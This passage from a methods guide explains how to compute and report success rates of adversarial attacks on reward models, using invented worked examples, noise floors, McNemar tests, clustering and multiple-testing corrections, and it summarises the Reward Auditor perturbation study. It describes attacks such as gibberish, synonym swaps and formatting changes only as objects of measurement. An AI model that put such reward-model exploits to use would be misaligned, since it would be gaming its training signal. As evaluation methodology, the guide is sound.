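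With a weak judge, it may be better to use the hand labels alone. In the invented example, the corrected excess has a standard error of about 6.5 points if the two groups are independent. Ignoring the judge and hand-labelling 80 random attempts from each group instead would have given a standard error of about 7 points. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches assuming unlimited judge verdicts. If a judge is wrong equally often in both directions, its error rate must be below about 15% for correcting its verdicts to beat using the same labels for a direct estimate. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

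If the evaluator keeps the judge and it counts few successes, annotators should mostly label attempts the judge did not count as successes. When these make up 95% of a group and annotators label 40 of them, each missed success they find raises the estimated success rate by more than 2 percentage points.

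## Computing and reporting a rate from start to finish

This example uses invented data. An evaluator attacks a reward model on 200 prompts and puts one ordinary response per prompt, the control, through the same selection step. A larger reward model supplies the gold rewards. An attempt counts as a success if its proxy reward is above the average for 20 other ordinary responses to the prompt and its gold reward is below their average. Each prompt falls into one of four cells.

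| | Control response fails | Control response succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked response succeeds | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Attacked response fails | 104 | 6 | 110 |
| Total | 176 | 24 | 200 |

The attacked responses succeed on 90 of 200 prompts, a raw rate of 45%. The control responses succeed on 24, a noise floor of 12%. The excess is 33 percentage points. Abbott's formula divides this by the 88% of prompts on which the control response failed, which gives 37.5%.

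### The margin of error on the excess

To find out how precise the excess is, give each prompt a score of +1 if only the attacked response succeeds, −1 if only the control response does, and 0 if they have the same result. The average score is 66/200, the excess of 33 points. Its standard error estimates how much that average would vary if the evaluator drew a new set of 200 prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating it from such per-question differences whenever two sets of results share their questions. With $b = 72$ prompts where only the attack succeeds, $c = 6$ where only the control does, and $n = 200$:

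$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{200}\sqrt{78 - 21.78} = 0.037.$$

The 95% interval is the excess plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives about 26 to 40 points. If many evaluators repeated the study with fresh prompts, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true excess.

Treating the attacked and control responses as two unrelated groups would give a standard error of 4.2 points instead of the paired 3.7. The paired standard error is smaller because the two arms tend to succeed on the same prompts. Both succeed on 18 prompts, compared with about 11 expected if their results were unrelated. A reader who knows only the 45% and 12% success rates can't calculate the paired standard error, which could be anywhere from 3.3 to 4.8 points depending on the overlap.

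The Abbott rate needs its own interval. The rate is one minus the ratio of the two failure counts, $1 - 110/176$. The logarithm of that ratio has a standard error of $\sqrt{78/(110 \times 176)} = 0.063$, so the interval runs from about 29% to 45%.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test checks whether an excess could be due to chance. It ignores the 122 prompts on which both responses had the same result, because they contain no evidence for either arm. If the attack did nothing, the other 78 prompts should split about evenly, with 39 in each direction. The test statistic measures how far they depart from that:

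$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{66^2}{78} = 55.8.$$

By chance alone, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about one time in twenty and 55.8 less than once in a trillion. For comparison, *Biostatistics*, a guide to two-by-two tables, applies the test to 156 patients. After surgery, 37 of them went from a short to a long walking distance, and 20 went from long to short. The statistic is 5.07, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 2.4% of the time.

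The test and the interval use different standard errors. McNemar's test assumes no true difference, so it leaves out the second term under the square root and uses 4.4 points. *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* describes both formulas and uses the test's formula to recover missing counts from a published p-value. A reader can do the same here from the two rates and the statistic of 55.8, since $66^2/55.8$ gives the 78 prompts with different results, and the four cells can then be calculated from that number and the rates.

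When the attack and the control differ on only a few prompts, the choice of test can decide whether the difference is statistically significant. Suppose only the attack succeeds on 9 prompts and only the control on 2. The exact version of McNemar's test gives a probability of 6.5%, just above the usual 5% limit. The mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed, gives 3.9%. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared the versions in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* and favour the mid-p test over the exact one, which is too cautious.

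An evaluator can also test the whole procedure by sampling a second set of control responses and comparing it with the first. The excess should be close to zero. If it is 10 points, something other than the attack, such as the order in which the judge saw the responses, is producing successes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind on two samples from the same model.

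### Confirming the counted successes by hand

Now suppose annotators read all 114 counted successes without knowing which arm each came from. They confirm that the response is worse than a typical answer in 72 of the 90 attacked cases (80%) and 12 of the 24 control cases (50%). The raw rate falls to 36% and the floor to 6%, so the excess is 30 points.

Every rejected success moves its prompt to another cell of the table, so the evaluator has to recount the cells before calculating a new interval. If both responses now succeed on 8 prompts, only the attack succeeds on 64, and only the control succeeds on 4, the standard error is 3.5 points and the interval runs from 23 to 37 points.

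This check corrects only for precision, so it leaves out successes that the gold model missed. Counting them could move the excess either way. If 5% of the uncounted attempts in each arm are successes, the rates become 38.8% and 10.4%, and the excess falls to 28.4 points. If 20% of the uncounted attacked responses are successes and none of the uncounted control responses are, the excess rises to 41 points. The check also leaves out the annotators' errors, which a second group of annotators could estimate.

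None of these intervals accounts for uncertainty from the choice of gold judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) breaks down the variance in a safety evaluation where three language models judged 141 responses. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and differences in how they treated particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. In this evaluation and an application on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included such sources of variance.

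Those percentages don't apply directly to an excess, because a lenient judge raises both the raw rate and the floor, so part of the effect cancels. But judges can disagree about attacked text in particular, as they did about the gibberish in Adv-RM's responses, and that disagreement doesn't cancel. Adding judges is a better use of money than repeating calls to one. Messing projects that three judges and three prompt wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design with five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only about 5% more, at 120 times the cost.

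### The same data under a stricter rule

The first rule accepts any gold loss above zero. The next table shows a recount of the 200 prompts that requires larger losses, measured in standard deviations of ordinary responses. The numbers are again invented, and the recount leaves out the hand check.

| Gold loss above | Both succeed | Only attack | Only control | Raw rate | Noise floor | Excess, with 95% interval | Abbott rate |
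|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 72 | 6 | 45% | 12% | 33 (26 to 40) | 37.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 58 | 4 | 30% | 3% | 27 (20 to 34) | 27.8% |
| 1.96 | 0 | 38 | 1 | 19% | 0.5% | 18.5 (13 to 24) | 18.6% |

As the threshold rises, the floor falls much faster than the raw rate. Requiring a loss of one standard deviation removes a third of the attacked successes and three quarters of the control successes. The excess drops by only 6 points. It also depends much less on the correction, because the floor is now a tenth of the raw rate instead of more than a quarter. In the last row the excess and the Abbott rate are almost the same because the floor is close to zero.

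The last floor is based on a single control success, so its precision is easy to misjudge. The usual normal approximation gives an interval from −0.5% to 1.5%, but a rate can't be negative. An exact binomial interval runs from about 0.01% to 2.8%. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), a paper on planning evaluations, cites a finding that normal-approximation intervals are unreliable for evaluations with a few hundred items or fewer, which includes most attack studies.

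### How many prompts are enough

The standard error of a single success rate $p$ over $n$ prompts is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 50 prompts, it is 7.1 percentage points for a rate of 50% and 5.3 points for a rate of 83%. The human-judged comparisons of Bukharin and colleagues use about 50 pairs per method, and the standard errors of their rates below 100% range from 4.9 to 6.1 points. Halving these errors would take four times as many pairs.

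The formula gives a standard error of zero when the measured rate is 0% or 100%, which is misleading. An attack with a true success rate of 94% would still succeed in all of 50 attempts about one time in twenty. An attack with a true rate of 2.3% would fail on all of 128 prompts about as often, so the several attacks that scored zero in the study's 128-prompt tests could have true rates that high.

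An excess is harder to measure than a single rate. With 50 prompts and the same proportions in the four cells, the interval for the worked example would run from 18 to 48 points instead of from 26 to 40. An evaluator can estimate the required number of prompts in advance from Miller's sample-size formula. To detect an excess of $\delta$ in 80% of studies at the usual 5% limit, with $v$ as the variance of the per-prompt scores, it requires

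$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, v}{\delta^2}.$$

For scores of +1, 0 and −1, $v$ is the share of prompts on which the two arms differ, minus $\delta^2$. If that share is 39%, as in the example, detecting an excess of 10 points takes about 300 prompts. The smallest excess the study would reliably detect is about 12 points with 200 prompts and about 23 points with 50. A pilot run with a few dozen prompts can give a rough estimate of the share, though it may be far from the true value.

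### Several responses per prompt

Suppose the 200 pairs of attacked and control responses came from only 25 prompts, with eight pairs each. Responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, as they did in the gibberish attack of Zhang and colleagues. If the scores of two pairs from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the estimate is $1 + 7 \times 0.5 = 4.5$ times what it would be if the pairs were independent. The standard error grows from 3.7 to 8.0 points, and the wider interval runs from 17 to 49.

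Miller measured this effect on benchmarks that ask several questions about each text. Accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark, DROP, but raised it by only 10% on another, RACE-H. An evaluator can't know which case applies without calculating both standard errors.

The bootstrap is the simplest way to handle grouped responses. The evaluator draws 25 prompts at random from the original 25, with replacement, and includes all of a prompt's attacked and control responses each time it is drawn. The evaluator then recalculates the raw rate, floor, excess and Abbott rate. The middle 95% of each quantity's values over several thousand repetitions is its interval. Drawing single responses instead would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, draws whole groups for this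 reason.

McNemar's test has a version for grouped data, which *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* applies to patients and relatives who each answered several questions. For prompt $k$ with $n_k$ pairs, let $b_k$ be the number in which only the attacked response succeeds and $c_k$ the number in which only the control does:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{\left(\sum_k (b_k - c_k)/n_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \left((b_k - c_k)/n_k\right)^2}.$$

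With one pair per prompt, this is the ordinary test. Neither method works well with very few groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* notes that both the grouped standard error and the grouped bootstrap come out too small in that case.

Adding prompts usually reduces the variance more than adding responses per prompt. In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Sampling two responses per question instead of one reduces the variance by a third, and sampling four reduces it by half, but no number of responses can reduce it by more than two thirds.

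### Testing many perturbations

An evaluator who tests ten useless perturbations at the 5% limit has a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" result if the tests are independent. Two common corrections are Holm's procedure, which limits the chance of even one false finding, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among all findings (the false discovery rate).

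Suppose an evaluator runs ten tests, and the six smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.019, 0.03 and 0.04. Without correction, all six count as findings at the 0.05 level. Benjamini-Hochberg compares the smallest with 0.005, the second with 0.010, the third with 0.015 and so on, and accepts every result up to the last one that passes, which gives four findings. Holm compares the smallest with 0.05/10 and the second with 0.05/9, then stops at the first failure, which gives one. Benjamini-Hochberg is usually the better choice when searching for weaknesses, because a false lead only adds some follow-up work. Either correction has to include every test the evaluator ran, as *evalci* does, and not just the ones in the paper.

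The largest application to reward models is *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 and tested 26 reward models with ten perturbations. Five changed the prompt, for example by adding typing errors or a random web link, and five changed the responses, for example by swapping in synonyms, adding Markdown formatting or translating the text.

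Instead of counting successful attacks, the study measures how far the perturbation lowers the Bradley-Terry probability that the reward model gives to the preferred response in each pair. To test whether the average fall could be chance, it flips the sign of each pair's change at random, recalculates the test statistic and repeats this many times. If $m$ of $B$ random versions show a fall at least as large as the real one, the p-value is $(m+1)/(B+1)$. The same procedure applied to the +1, 0 and −1 scores of an attack count is a one-sided exact McNemar test.

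By that formula, the smallest possible probability with 999 random versions is 0.001. If only one of the 260 combinations of model and perturbation had a real effect, it would need a probability below 0.0002 to pass Benjamini-Hochberg, which requires at least 5,199 random versions. Zang and colleagues use a variant of the procedure that sets a more lenient limit for a group of perturbations in which real effects seem common.

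On the chat questions of the RM-Bench benchmark, 22 of the 26 reward models became significantly less confident under at least one perturbation. The paper's text reports that 21 models failed under both kinds of perturbation, but the significance marks in its results table show 15, with another seven failing only when the responses changed. Translation caused a significant drop in confidence for 22 models, and synonyms did so for 20. The models were much steadier on mathematics and code.

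The test is one-sided and detects only falls in confidence. When Markdown formatting changed the responses, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B became more confident by about half a standard deviation of the per-pair changes, and this increase is unmarked in the table. A one-sided test suits a study of lost reliability, but an evaluator who wants to know whether formatting changes the score at all needs a two-sided test.

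Zang and colleagues also trained language models on ten of the reward models, each once in a clean setting and once with perturbations. The larger a reward model's measured loss of confidence, the less often the language model from the perturbed setting beat its clean counterpart, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The change in preference accuracy had a correlation of only −0.26, which could be due to chance. This result supports recording score changes alongside counts, but it is weaker than it looks because five of the ten reward models came from the steady end and five from the fragile end, and choosing extremes tends to inflate a correlation.

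### What a published rate has to state

Another group can recompute a success rate only if the publication includes the following.

1. The exact versions of the reward model and the gold judge, along with the judge's prompt, temperature, treatment of ties and order of presentation.
2. The source and number of prompts, and how many the evaluator removed and why.
3. The number of candidates per prompt, the search effort and the rule for choosing among the candidates, for attacked and control responses separately.
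4. The reference, including how many ordinary responses it contains and which language model wrote them.
5. The cutoffs for proxy gain and gold loss with their units, and whether the evaluator fixed them before seeing any results.
6. The denominator, and whether it counts prompts, responses or pairs.
7. The four cells of the paired table for each threshold. The raw rate, floor, excess and Abbott rate all follow from them.
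8. Standard errors, with the number of prompts and the number of groups if prompts or responses are related. Miller suggests printing the standard error in parentheses, which here would give 45% (3.5), 12% (2.3) and 33 points (3.7).
9. The human labels, including how the evaluator chose the attempts to label and how many the annotators confirmed in each arm, among both counted and uncounted attempts. Lee and colleagues consider such labels essential for any result that depends on an LLM judge.
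10. The number of attacks, perturbations and reward models tested, including those left out of the paper, and the correction for multiple tests.

A file with one row per attempt, giving the prompt, the arm, both scores, the reference averages and the verdict, would let readers check most of these items and apply other thresholds.

### Signs that a rate has no floor

The clearest sign of a missing noise floor is a results table in which every row is an attack. Such a table shows which attack is strongest, but not how often ordinary responses would succeed. A weak attack that succeeds at a similar, modest rate against every reward model should also raise suspicion. For example, synonym swapping succeeded 13% to 20% of the time by human judgment in the study by Bukharin and colleagues, and ordinary disagreement could produce rates of that size.

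Some papers include a baseline that can't serve as a noise floor, such as random text, unedited responses from pairs included only if the reward model ordered them correctly, or one try per prompt when the attack gets fifty. Stating that the cutoff marks the bottom 5% of ordinary responses doesn't establish a floor either, unless the paper also reports how many ordinary responses met the whole counting rule.
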